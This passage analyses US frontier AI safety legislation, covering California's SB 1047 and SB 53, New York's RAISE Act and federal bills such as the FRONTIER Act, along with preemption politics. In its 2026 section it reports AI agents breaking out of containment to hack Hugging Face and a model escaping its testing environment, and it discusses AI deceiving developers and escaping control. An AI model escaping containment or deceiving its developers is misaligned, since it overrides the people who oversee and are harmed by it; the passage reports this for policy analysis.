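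The attorney general could sue developers who broke these rules. If a violation caused death, injury or property damage, or put the public in imminent danger, the penalty could reach 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and 30% for a later violation. For a model that took $1 billion of computing to train, the maximum penalties would be $100 million and $300 million. A court deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care would consider, among other things, how the developer's protocol compared with those of its competitors.

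The encyclopedia article *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* records final votes of 48–16 in the Assembly and 30–9 in the Senate. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house, or 54 votes in the Assembly and 27 in the Senate, so the bill was six votes short in the Assembly. An override was even less likely than that gap suggests, because California legislators almost never override a governor.

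Three advocacy groups sponsored the bill: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action. Many in Silicon Valley, including OpenAI, opposed it (Gluck, 2024, *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill*). The California Chamber of Commerce argued that it would have "stifled AI innovation" (CalChamber). Eight of California's members of Congress also intervened against it, which is unusual for a state bill.

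### Why Newsom vetoed it

In his *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill selected models by cost and computing power instead of danger. He warned that smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public "a false sense of security." He also complained that it applied strict standards to even the most basic uses of a large model, and he wanted rules based on more evidence about what AI systems could do.

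Newsom probably vetoed SB 1047 mainly because of what it required of the companies it covered, rather than because of his objection to its threshold. SB 53, which he signed, uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations. It also reserves most of its duties for companies with annual revenue above $500 million, so it is no better at reaching a small but dangerous model. A badly chosen threshold does less damage, however, when companies only have to publish documents.

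Newsom still wanted some kind of law. He wrote that California must not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and that it might have to act alone if Congress did nothing. He also convened a group of experts, including the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, to help design workable rules, according to TechRepublic's *California Governor Vetoes Proposed AI Safety Bill*. Legislators therefore had a good idea of what he might sign.

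### From the expert report to SB 53

The experts published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025. Its principle was "trust but verify", meaning that companies would manage the risks of their own models and disclose how they did so, and the government would check their claims.

Wiener was already sponsoring SB 53, which the state Senate had passed 37–0 (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025). In July he used the report to expand it into a much larger transparency bill (Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*). The expanded bill received 59 votes in the Assembly (FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence models*) and passed its final Senate vote 29–8 (LegiScan's *CA SB53*).

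The narrower bill got 11 more votes in the Assembly than SB 1047 and one fewer in the Senate. Wiener already had majorities for the stronger bill, so he needed to win over only Newsom.

The table compares SB 1047 with the text of the new law in GovBuddy's *SB 53*.

| Provision | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (signed) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | Must meet a duty of reasonable care | Company sets its own rules, publishes them and must follow them | Weakened |
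| Release of a model that poses unreasonable risk | Banned | No ban | Dropped |
| Full shutdown | Required capability | Not required | Dropped |
| Independent audit | Every year | Not required | Dropped |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Mostly weakened |
| Whistleblower protection | Employees, contractors, unpaid safety advisers and officers | Employees responsible for managing serious safety risks | Weakened |
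| Maximum penalty | 10% of training compute cost, then 30% | $1 million per violation | Weakened |
| Updates to the threshold | State agency, with the board's approval | State agency can only recommend changes to the legislature | Weakened |
| Customer checks by computing providers | Required | Not required | Dropped |
| Plan for a public computing cluster | Included | Included | Kept |
| Public report with each new model | Not required | Required | Added |
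| Summaries of risks from internal use | Not required | Normally every three months | Added |

SB 53 does slightly more than require reporting, because the attorney general can seek a penalty from a large developer that breaks its own published framework. If a company promised to have outsiders test every model for help with biological weapons and then skipped a test, the state could sue. But the company decides how strong its promises are, and it can change them as long as it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days. For the smallest company that counts as large, the maximum penalty is about 0.2% of annual revenue.

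Some of the narrowing came late. Earlier drafts would have let the attorney general update the law's definitions by regulation, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments also limited which employees the law would protect. An engineer who discovered a danger outside their own job would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

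Two of the three groups that sponsored SB 1047 also sponsored SB 53. Unlike labor's strongest allies in 1949, they accepted a compromise after losing the bill they wanted.

### How New York rewrote the RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, three months before Newsom signed SB 53. The votes were 58–1 in the Senate and 119–22 in the Assembly, according to Longterm Wiki's *S6953B / A6453B*. Like SB 1047, the bill barred large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

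Both votes exceeded the two-thirds needed to override a veto. But legislators who vote for a bill may not vote to override a governor of their own party. New York also has an alternative to a veto, in which the governor signs a bill after legislators promise to pass a "chapter amendment" that changes it.

Hochul opened the negotiations with a nearly word-for-word copy of SB 53, according to City & State (2025), and legislators won back only a handful of stronger provisions. Industry lobbyists pressed her to remove the ban on risky releases, and she agreed (WAMC, 2025). She explained that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity" (quoted in DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). She signed the original bill on December 19, 2025 and the amendment on March 27, 2026. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

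Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) sets out most of the changes.

| Provision | Passed in June 2025 | As amended in March 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release of a model that poses unreasonable risk | Banned | No ban | Dropped |
| Safety plan | Safety and security protocol | Framework copied from SB 53 | Replaced |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours, or 24 if lives are in imminent danger | Kept, with a shorter deadline added |
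| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million | Weakened |
| Deaths or serious injuries that define the worst harms | 100 or more | More than 50 | Broadened |
| Test for a large developer | Spending on computing | Annual revenue above $500 million | Changed |
| Public report with each new model | Not required | Required | Added |
| Registration and fees | Not required | Large developers register and help pay for oversight | Added |
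| Regulator | Homeland security division | New office in the Department of Financial Services, with power to make rules | Strengthened |

Cooley also lists an annual audit and a section on employee protection among the provisions the amendment removed. However, the bill that passed in June, New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, has no such section. Cooley may have been using an earlier draft for comparison, in which case legislators might also have dropped the audit before they voted.

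The new regulator is New York legislators' most valuable gain, because it can consider additional reporting requirements without another law. California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports there, has no such general power.

### What happened in 2026

SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. The legislature found that the major developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily, but that their reporting was inconsistent and insufficient. The law made the practice compulsory and standardized it. But in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, Moses (2026) complained that companies' risk reports still underestimated threats and left out important incidents.

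Individual incident reports are exempt from California's public records law. Starting in January 2027, the state must produce an annual summary, but its figures will be anonymous and combined, so readers will not be able to see which company had a problem, as they could in the old coal mine reports.

The reporting rule also missed an important case. OpenAI agents broke out of their containment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, but the state concluded that the incident fell below SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

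The law's definition of a "critical safety incident" explains how this could happen. Losing control of a model or having its weights stolen (the numbers that determine how it behaves) counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. The other two categories are harm from a catastrophe and a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially increases the risk of one. A break-in that hurts nobody can therefore fall outside all four categories.

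SB 1047 defined incidents more broadly, to include a model acting on its own and critical failures of technical controls, if the event demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. OpenAI would probably have had to report the hack within 72 hours, though it could have disputed how much the risk had increased. New York adopted the definition California enacted, so its faster deadline would not have helped even if the law had been in force.

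In September 2026, after several such incidents, Newsom ordered state agencies to plan new safety rules. LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) described the order as reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed. The resulting recommendations, in Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), came out on November 18:

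- baseline safety standards that the state would set
- mandatory independent testing during training, development and deployment
- wider incident reporting
- state power to order an emergency shutdown
- power to limit AI systems that design their own successors

None of these is law yet, and Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so another governor will decide whether to sign them. Newsom signed two narrower bills in 2026. SB 813 creates a system of approved organizations that can audit AI developers, and AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors, starting in 2029. According to Moses, neither bill requires developers to get an audit.

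New York's AI oversight office made its first full-time hire in September, when Governor Hochul said the state might also require an AI "kill switch" (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026). In November, Attorney General Letitia James created a unit to enforce the RAISE Act, and the oversight office opened registration for large developers (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026). Hochul has promised more AI regulation in 2027 (Wilson, *AI regulation will be a key topic in State of the State*, 2026).

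Illinois enacted a similar disclosure law in mid-2026. KPMG (2026) suggests that the state laws could together become a national standard in practice.

### A first step or a replacement?

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the best case for SB 53. Governments may lock in bad rules if they regulate AI too early, or leave people exposed to serious risks if they wait. Disclosure gives them evidence while they decide. Singer and colleagues call the law a "critical first step" but say California still needs to make sure it hears about serious incidents.

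The law also has not reduced demand for stronger rules, unlike private health insurance in the 1940s, which reduced demand for national health insurance. Less than 11 months after SB 53 took effect, the governor who had insisted on a narrow bill was recommending mandatory standards. Some of his proposals would extend SB 53's reporting system.

But that reporting system was probably not what changed his mind. The order followed alarm over AI systems escaping control, and SB 53 did not require a report of the Hugging Face hack. The same incidents might have pushed California toward stronger rules even without a disclosure law.

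*California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) argued that California traded away safety and liability provisions after industry lobbying. Wiener now says Newsom should have signed the original bill, SB 1047. Its audits would have begun in 2026. If California requires independent testing in an ordinary bill passed in 2027, the requirement would usually take effect in January 2028, two years later. It is hard to say whether SB 1047 would have prevented the hack, since the bill addressed much larger harms.

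For California, both arguments are partly right. The veto blocked duties that the legislature had approved, but once Newsom had rejected them, the realistic alternative to SB 53 in 2025 was probably no law. The objection is stronger in New York, where legislators had passed a ban on risky releases by a margin nominally large enough to override a veto. SB 53 made it easier for Hochul to resist that ban, because she could offer a weaker law, already enacted by another large state, as the model for revising New York's bill.

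### One governor to persuade

In both states the legislature favored action and sponsors did not have to overcome a filibuster, but the governor could veto a bill. Newsom and Hochul belonged to the majority party and wanted some law, so sponsors could find out what the governor would accept and draft the bill accordingly.

Part of the industry also accepted the narrower bills. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 shortly before its final passage. Tech:NYC (2025), which represents New York technology companies, welcomed the RAISE Act's alignment with California because it reduced the number of different rules companies had to follow. Disclosure also required fairly little extra work from developers that already published most of the required documents.

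To enact a federal disclosure bill in the Congress that meets in January 2027, Senate Democrats, with 56 seats, would need four Republican votes to end a filibuster, and then Trump's signature. Trump has asked Congress to override state AI laws, so he might sign the bill only if it displaced the laws of California and New York.

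## Federal frontier AI frameworks and the fight over state law

Trump cannot get Congress to override state AI laws without some Democratic votes, and from January Democrats will need some Republican votes to impose federal safety duties, so preemption is the obvious thing to trade. Several of the broad AI proposals of 2026 include a version of this trade, in which the largest developers accept federal rules and outside checks and states give up some of their power over those developers.

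Members of Congress made at least seven broad proposals on frontier AI between September 2025 and December 2026. None had passed either house by early December.

### Preemption with nothing in return

In May 2025 the House passed, by a single vote, a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains that the ban would have covered laws that "limit," "restrict" or "regulate" AI models and systems. It would have exempted laws that made AI easier to build or use.

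This moratorium offered no federal safety rules in place of the state ones. It was part of a reconciliation bill, so Republicans, who held 53 Senate seats, could have passed it without any Democratic votes, but they could not agree among themselves. Ted Cruz of Texas, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, and Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee worked out a five-year version, but Blackburn abandoned it. On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

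The margin overstates the opposition, since even Cruz voted for removal once the compromise had collapsed and he had nothing left to defend. The vote is better read as evidence that preemption by itself could not win 50 votes in a Republican Senate.

Trump then tried to act without Congress. In an executive order of December 11, 2025, he directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to list the state laws it considered most burdensome. He also threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from the states with those laws. Truman could desegregate the army by order because he commanded it, but Trump has no such authority over state legislatures and cannot repeal their laws by executive order.

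California's SB 53 took effect three weeks after the order, and New York and Illinois went ahead with laws of their own. The case for a bargain might have been weaker if the order had led courts to hold state laws preempted, but a federal statute is still the surest way to displace them.

In the order, Trump also asked his advisers to draft such a statute, with exceptions for child safety, data centers and states' own use of AI. The White House published its legislative recommendations in March 2026. It asked Congress to preempt state laws that unduly burden AI, keep states from regulating how companies develop models, and avoid creating a new federal body to write AI rules. The recommendations included protections for children and creators, but not the duties on frontier developers that safety groups wanted.

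In June Trump moved slightly closer to those groups by signing an order that set up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models before their release.

### The Great American AI Act

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, had already written a bill that combined both halves of the trade. The *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025* (Ball, 2025) proposed transparency rules for frontier developers and a three-year "national learning period" to prevent a patchwork of state regulation.

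On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a much larger draft with a similar exchange. Two more members from each party joined them. The 269-page Great American AI Act took most of its safety provisions from the state laws. Large developers would publish safety frameworks, describe each new model and report serious incidents to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing office. The draft also required audits, which California had dropped. A federally licensed organization would conduct them every six months. Fines could reach $1 million a day, and both federal and state attorneys general could enforce the rules.

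In return, for three years states could not enforce laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. A document from Trahan's office, quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), described the California, New York and Illinois safety laws as "federalized." The draft itself did not distinguish between federalizing those laws and preempting them.

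The limit to "development" is hard to apply. A state law on how companies offer chatbots to the public probably regulates use. But the Future of Privacy Forum notes that if the law requires a company to retrain a chatbot before offering it, the law might count as regulating development, and a court would have to decide.

Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported that House Democrats rejected the bill within hours and that labor unions and consumer advocates also opposed it. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, was already running advertisements in Massachusetts to press Trahan on the issue. Its president, Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman, called preemption a "generational mistake."

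The draft also covered much besides safety. It would have required employers to give 60 days' notice of mass layoffs caused substantially by AI, ordered a study of government pressure on AI companies over speech, and renewed a law on sharing information about cyberattacks. Each of these provisions could attract supporters, but also opponents who had no objection to the safety rules.

### The FRONTIER Act

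Seven weeks later the same six sponsors introduced a narrower bill. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, kept the safety rules and left out most of the rest. It applies to companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and it adds duties as a company gets bigger.

| Developer | Revenue and AI spending over the past 36 months | Duties added at this level |
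|---|---|---|
| Frontier | No minimum | Publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an auditor every year; report catastrophic risks, including those from internal use |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending | Submit to continuing assessment by a licensed verification organization |

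The yearly audit checks whether a company has followed its own framework, while the continuing assessment, done by a verification organization, checks whether the framework and the company's safeguards are good enough. A new under secretary of commerce would license these organizations and set minimum requirements for the frameworks, whereas SB 53 lets each company decide how much to promise.

The standard for "good enough" safeguards is fairly generous. They are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the size and probability of both. Suppose, hypothetically, that a model is expected to bring $100 billion of benefits and has a 1% chance of causing a $5 trillion disaster. The expected loss is $50 billion, so the model could pass, although many people would not accept a 1% chance of a disaster that large, whatever the benefits.

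It is also unclear how well anyone could carry out the assessments. OpenAI published its own blueprint for a federal law in June. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objected that the blueprint's risk evaluations and outside audits depended on methods that do not yet exist. The FRONTIER Act, which gives the under secretary 180 days to write the rules for verification organizations, has the same problem. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a group that promotes such organizations, argues that competing verifiers can adapt faster than fixed rules. That may be true once competing verifiers exist.

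The bill's incident-reporting rules are stronger than those in the state laws it would replace. It would count loss of control over a model as a critical safety incident even if nobody was hurt, so OpenAI would probably have had to report the Hugging Face hack, which fell below California's threshold. The sponsors had such cases in mind. In *Trahan, Obernolte Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, cited a model that had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week.

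The bill also lets the secretary of commerce stop a company from developing, releasing or internally using a model:

1. The secretary makes a preliminary determination that the model presents an imminent catastrophic risk and issues a provisional order. The developer first gets a chance to fix the problem, unless there is no time.
2. The developer has ten days to request a hearing, and the secretary must decide the matter within 30 days of the request.
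3. The provisional order lapses after 45 days at most, unless the secretary makes a full written finding and issues a final order.
4. The final order lasts 90 days. The secretary can renew it only by making a new finding.

Breaking an order could cost a company $10 million a day, or $450 million if it ignored a provisional order for 45 days. Willful violations could bring up to ten years in prison. Developers would also benefit, because no other federal official, including the president, could restrict a model over imminent catastrophic risk except through this procedure.

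Two other details favor developers. The under secretary could raise the coverage thresholds but not lower them, so the law could not easily cover a smaller company that learned to build a dangerous model cheaply. The new bill also left out the June draft's whistleblower protection. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, called the omission odd because the bill gives employees a confidential way to report incidents but does not stop their employer from firing them for it.

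### What narrower preemption changed

The FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing new duties on AI developers in three areas: disclosure about catastrophic risks, outside audits and evaluations, and incident reporting. States could still protect children, regulate how people use AI and set rules for their own agencies. They could also opt in to receive the federal reports and sue companies that broke the federal rules.

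This won over some opponents. Public Knowledge, a consumer group, had opposed the June draft because its preemption clause went too far, but it called the new bill "the best proposal (so far)," according to *ICYMI*, a release from Rep. Lori Trahan's office on the group's analysis. Encode AI, a sponsor of SB 1047 in California, called the bill a step in the right direction. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI considered it the best AI safety bill introduced anywhere, but thought passing it would be "a pretty heavy lift."

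The FRONTIER Act's preemption clause is narrower than the one in the June draft, but it has no expiry date, so its opponents would have to pass another federal law to remove it. The June draft would have given states their powers back after three years.

Its wording may also not do quite what the sponsors want. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the targets. But the bill forbids "new substantive obligations," and a state could argue that duties already in force are not new. The clause also does not directly address state bans on risky releases or emergency shutdown powers. Read literally, it could displace SB 53's disclosure rules while leaving California free to enact the stricter ban that Newsom vetoed. A court might well find that such a ban conflicted with the federal law on other grounds, but the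 companies would not want to depend on that.

Timing is a simpler problem. Preemption would start when the bill became law, but developers would have up to a year to publish their federal frameworks. The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute, which supports the bill, wants state laws to remain in force until the federal replacements are ready. That would close the gap with little added burden on the companies.

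### The Senate draft, the SAFE AI Act and Cantwell's framework

Senate negotiators were considering stronger duties. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarized a Reuters report on talks among John Thune, the Republican majority leader, Cruz, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. The bill under discussion would give developers a duty of care, requiring them to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. The bill would also override state laws.

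These are close to the provisions that made SB 1047 controversial in 2024. Two years later, Republican leaders were willing at least to discuss them, although they had not published any text or settled how much power the government would have. The negotiators also disagreed about who should run the safety tests. Klobuchar insisted that companies work with government experts to test and verify their models.

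In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. It would make the most powerful developers submit their models to the Department of Energy for testing before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The Senate sent the bill to Cruz's Commerce Committee, where it remained.

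Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on that committee and its likely next chair, had proposed her own frontier AI framework by early October 2026. Londono (2026) reviewed it in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. Londono thought a federal framework could benefit consumers and companies, but only as a single law that preempted state laws.

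Representatives Sara Jacobs of California and Don Beyer of Virginia, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, took the opposite approach. On November 19 they published an outline of the SAFE AI Act, which would require safety frameworks, incident reports and outside checks, with civil penalties and an emergency power to stop dangerous models. States could adopt stricter rules, since Jacobs called the bill "a floor – not a ceiling" in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Maloy also wanted room for Utah to set its own safeguards. The sponsors released a full discussion draft on December 2, according to Targeted News Service.

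The table compares the four bipartisan frameworks of 2026. The row for the FRONTIER Act describes the bill as introduced in July.

| Proposal | Main requirements | Enforcement | State law | Stage reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act (June) | Frameworks, incident reports, audits every six months | Federal and state attorneys general; up to $1 million a day | Preempts laws on AI development for three years | Replaced by the FRONTIER Act |
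| FRONTIER Act (July) | Frameworks, incident reports, audits, continuing assessment of the largest developers | Federal and state attorneys general; emergency orders from the commerce secretary | Preempts three kinds of safety law, with no expiry date | House committees |
| Senate draft (September) | Duty of care | Federal power to block releases, with appeal to the courts | Preempts state AI laws | Private negotiations |
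| SAFE AI Act (November) | Frameworks, incident reports, outside checks | Civil penalties; emergency power to stop models | Leaves stricter state laws in force | Discussion draft of December 2 |

The duties are similar enough that their sponsors could probably combine them. The column on state law is where they would have trouble.

### One national rule or a federal floor

Supporters of a single national rule mostly argue that differing state laws raise costs. A company that releases one model nationwide would rather follow one set of rules than 50, and Londono expects a patchwork to be "costly, confusing, and self-defeating." So far, the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) counts only three states with frontier safety laws, all built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. New York's law largely copies California's. The deadlines for reporting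 incidents differ, and Illinois requires independent audits, but a developer could comply with all three laws by following the strictest provisions of each.

The argument for preemption is stronger when applied to laws that states have not passed yet. Newsom's advisers have recommended binding safety standards and mandatory testing, and Hochul has raised the idea of a kill switch. If several states required different tests, companies might have to run many versions, and one large state could in effect decide which models the whole country gets. Developers therefore gain more from preemption as states become more ambitious. That may explain why OpenAI, which opposed SB 1047, now favors what it calls "reverse federalism," in which Congress would write the state laws into federal law and then preempt the states.

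Expertise is a better reason for federal rules. The federal government has classified intelligence and weapons scientists, and without them a state agency could not easily judge whether a model helps someone build a nuclear weapon. But a federal law that set minimum standards and let states go further would use that expertise just as well as one that barred stricter state rules. Expertise is therefore a stronger argument for passing a federal law than for removing state ones.

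Advocates of a federal floor point out that states have acted while Congress has not. In a September 16 letter from Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), a coalition including the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Consumer Reports and the conservative Institute for Family Studies asked the Senate for binding standards set by the government, mandatory independent audits and continued freedom for states to go further. The coalition also warned Congress not to trade strong state laws for weaker federal ones. Public Knowledge, which supported the FRONTIER Act, also signed the letter, so it evidently accepted limited preemption without wanting it.

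The floor's supporters also worry about what happens after a federal law passes. Congress took 17 years to replace the coal safety act of 1952, even though Truman had listed its faults on the day he signed it. An AI law with similar faults would be worse if states could not fill the gaps. The FRONTIER Act partly addresses this worry by requiring the under secretary to review the requirements for safety frameworks every year. But a president who disliked the law could appoint officials who left the requirements weak, and state attorneys general could then sue only over violations of the existing rules.

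On policy alone, the case for a floor seems stronger, at least until state laws diverge much more than they have. But a floor is much weaker as a bargain, because it would give developers new federal duties and leave them exposed to every future state law. Companies that oppose regulation would gain almost nothing from it. Its Republican supporters would have to want the safety rules for their own sake, or care about states' rights, as Maloy apparently does. Expiry dates, limits on subject matter and enforcement by state attorneys general are attempts to find terms both sides would accept.

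### A ban instead of a framework

Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, reject the premise of this bargain. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in September 2026, would outlaw AI systems far more capable than people and systems with certain "precursor" traits. It would also pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence.

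If a superintelligent system could permanently escape human control, an incident report would arrive too late, and a fine would not deter a company that no longer controlled its model. Inspectors could learn from one mine explosion and prevent the next, but people who fear superintelligence doubt that there would be a second chance. Their argument depends on how likely a permanent loss of control is, and on whether regulators could recognize a dangerous system early enough to stop it under a law like the FRONTIER Act.

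Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) made the main practical objection, arguing that the list of traits would cover systems people already use. A looser definition might miss the systems the sponsors fear. Sanders urged a ban again in a Senate speech in early December, but Casar has also begun to promote a smaller measure, a ban on AI that builds better AI, which he named in November as a priority for the next Congress. Hickenlooper wants the Senate to consider the same idea, and Newsom's advisers have recommended state powers to limit such systems, so this part of the bill has supporters who have not endorsed the rest.

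### Where the bills stopped

The FRONTIER Act stalled in the House, before it could face a filibuster or a veto. It was sent to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee, and in September LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* still listed it as pending in Energy and Commerce. On September 16, the day of the coalition's letter to the Senate, Trahan and Beyer led members of both parties in urging House leaders to act immediately, but the leaders did not bring the bill to a vote. The bill had lost support on the left because it preempted state law, and it would have created a new regulator, which the White House recommendations had advised against.

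The sponsors also had little time, since they introduced the bill less than four months before an election. Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat and one of the six sponsors, had said that Congress needed a bill that could pass and get the president's signature that session. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* shows that the group, one of the most active on safety, still objected to preemption and the lack of a whistleblower channel after seven weeks of revision.

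In the Senate, Cruz canceled a committee session on AI legislation before the August recess because he wanted to concentrate on child safety. He said in September that the committee might hold one, but the negotiators had not published a bill when voters gave Democrats the majority in November. The SAFE AI Act came too late for this Congress, and its sponsors are still asking for comments. Bills that have not passed will expire on January 3, 2027, so even the FRONTIER Act will need a new number and new committee hearings.

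Hickenlooper's proposed select committee on AI might help with one part of this, since AI bills currently fall between committees whose chairs have other priorities. Brien McMahon's special committee solved a similar problem for atomic energy in 1946. But the Senate would have to give the new committee the power to send bills to the floor, which many select committees lack. Without that power, it could hold hearings and build a record, but another committee would still have to send the bill to the floor. The Commerce Committee, which Cantwell would chair, would also have to give up some of its jurisdiction.

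The election also changes the bargain, because Republican leaders will no longer decide which bills get a vote in the House. A Democratic House could probably pass a federal floor such as the SAFE AI Act without many Republican votes. In the Senate, the bill would still need some Republican votes to end a filibuster, and Thune and Cruz have so far negotiated only over a bill that preempts the states. Trump would also have little reason to sign a law without preemption.

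## Narrow federal AI bills and provisions in the defense bill

While the broad frameworks stalled, Congress passed a few narrow measures on AI. The most important stand-alone law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of May 2025, deals with intimate images posted without the subject's consent. Most of the other measures are sections of the annual defense bill, and in early December 2026 congressional leaders were preparing to add strict limits on AI chip sales to China.

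### How many AI bills become law

The Brennan Center for Justice, a policy institute at New York University, counted more than 150 AI bills in the 118th Congress (2023–24) and found that none had become law. It evidently counted only standalone bills, because both defense acts of that Congress contained sections on AI. Stanford University's AI Index, which counts any bill that mentions AI, found more than 200 proposed in 2024 alone and a handful enacted.

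Figures for the 119th Congress (2025–26) are rougher. In September 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026) mentioned dozens of bills to regulate the industry or help it grow. The number is probably in the hundreds by Stanford's broader definition.

None of the 150 AI bills became law, but this is weak evidence that AI bills face unusual resistance. Only 1–2% of all bills introduced in a modern Congress become law, so 150 ordinary bills would have produced about two laws.

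The table lists the main AI measures that became law in the two Congresses.

| Law | Main AI measures |
|---|---|
| Defense act for fiscal 2024 (December 2023) | Rewards for finding flaws in the Pentagon's AI models; a prize for tools that detect and label AI-generated content |
| Defense act for fiscal 2025 (December 2024) | A policy of keeping people in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons |
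| TAKE IT DOWN Act (May 2025) | A ban on publishing intimate images without consent, including AI fakes |
| Budget reconciliation act (July 2025) | $150 million for the Energy Department to prepare scientific data and start work on "self-improving" AI models for science |
| Defense act for fiscal 2026 (December 2025) | Rules for the Pentagon's own AI; limits on American investment in Chinese AI |

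None of these laws governs how a frontier developer tests a model or when it releases one. The Energy Department money looks odd now that Senator Hickenlooper and Representative Casar want Congress to consider banning AI that improves itself.

### The TAKE IT DOWN Act

The act makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish an intimate image of an identifiable person without consent, whether the image is real or AI-generated. Offenders face up to two years in prison, or three if the victim is a minor. Websites and apps that host users' posts must remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person it shows. They had until May 2026 to set up a process for these requests, and the Federal Trade Commission enforces the removal rule.

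Senators Ted Cruz, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, sponsored the bill. María Elvira Salazar, a Florida Republican, and Madeleine Dean, a Pennsylvania Democrat, led it in the House. The Senate passed it without a recorded vote in February 2025. The House passed it 409 to 2 in April, with two Republicans opposed, and Trump signed it on May 19.

Few members had a reason to object. Nearly every state already punished people who published real intimate images without consent, so Congress was mostly extending a familiar rule to fakes. The harm was easy to understand, and Melania Trump, the first lady, campaigned for the bill. Large technology companies, including Meta and Google, supported it. The bill gave them some extra work as hosts of users' posts but no duties as developers of AI models, even those that generate images.

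Civil liberties groups such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation opposed the removal rule. They argued that 48 hours was too short to check a complaint, so platforms would delete lawful material to be safe, and that the bill had no penalty for false complaints. Trump added to the concern in March 2025 when he told Congress that he would use the law himself. The objections were reasonable but won almost no votes in Congress.

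Even the TAKE IT DOWN Act needed two attempts. The Senate first passed it in December 2024, and leaders put it into a year-end spending bill. The Act failed along with that bill after Trump and Elon Musk attacked the spending bill for unrelated reasons.

### What the defense bill can carry

The National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) is a more reliable vehicle than most spending bills, because Congress has passed one every year for more than half a century. A measure on another subject usually gets into it in this way:

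1. The armed services committee in each house writes its own version, and other members propose amendments.
2. In the Senate, the committee's chair gathers many of the amendments into a single package, called a manager's amendment.
3. Leaders of the two houses negotiate a final text. If a measure belongs to another committee's field, that committee's leaders normally have to agree to it.
4. Each house votes on the whole text, usually with no chance to remove one part.
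5. The president signs or vetoes all of it.

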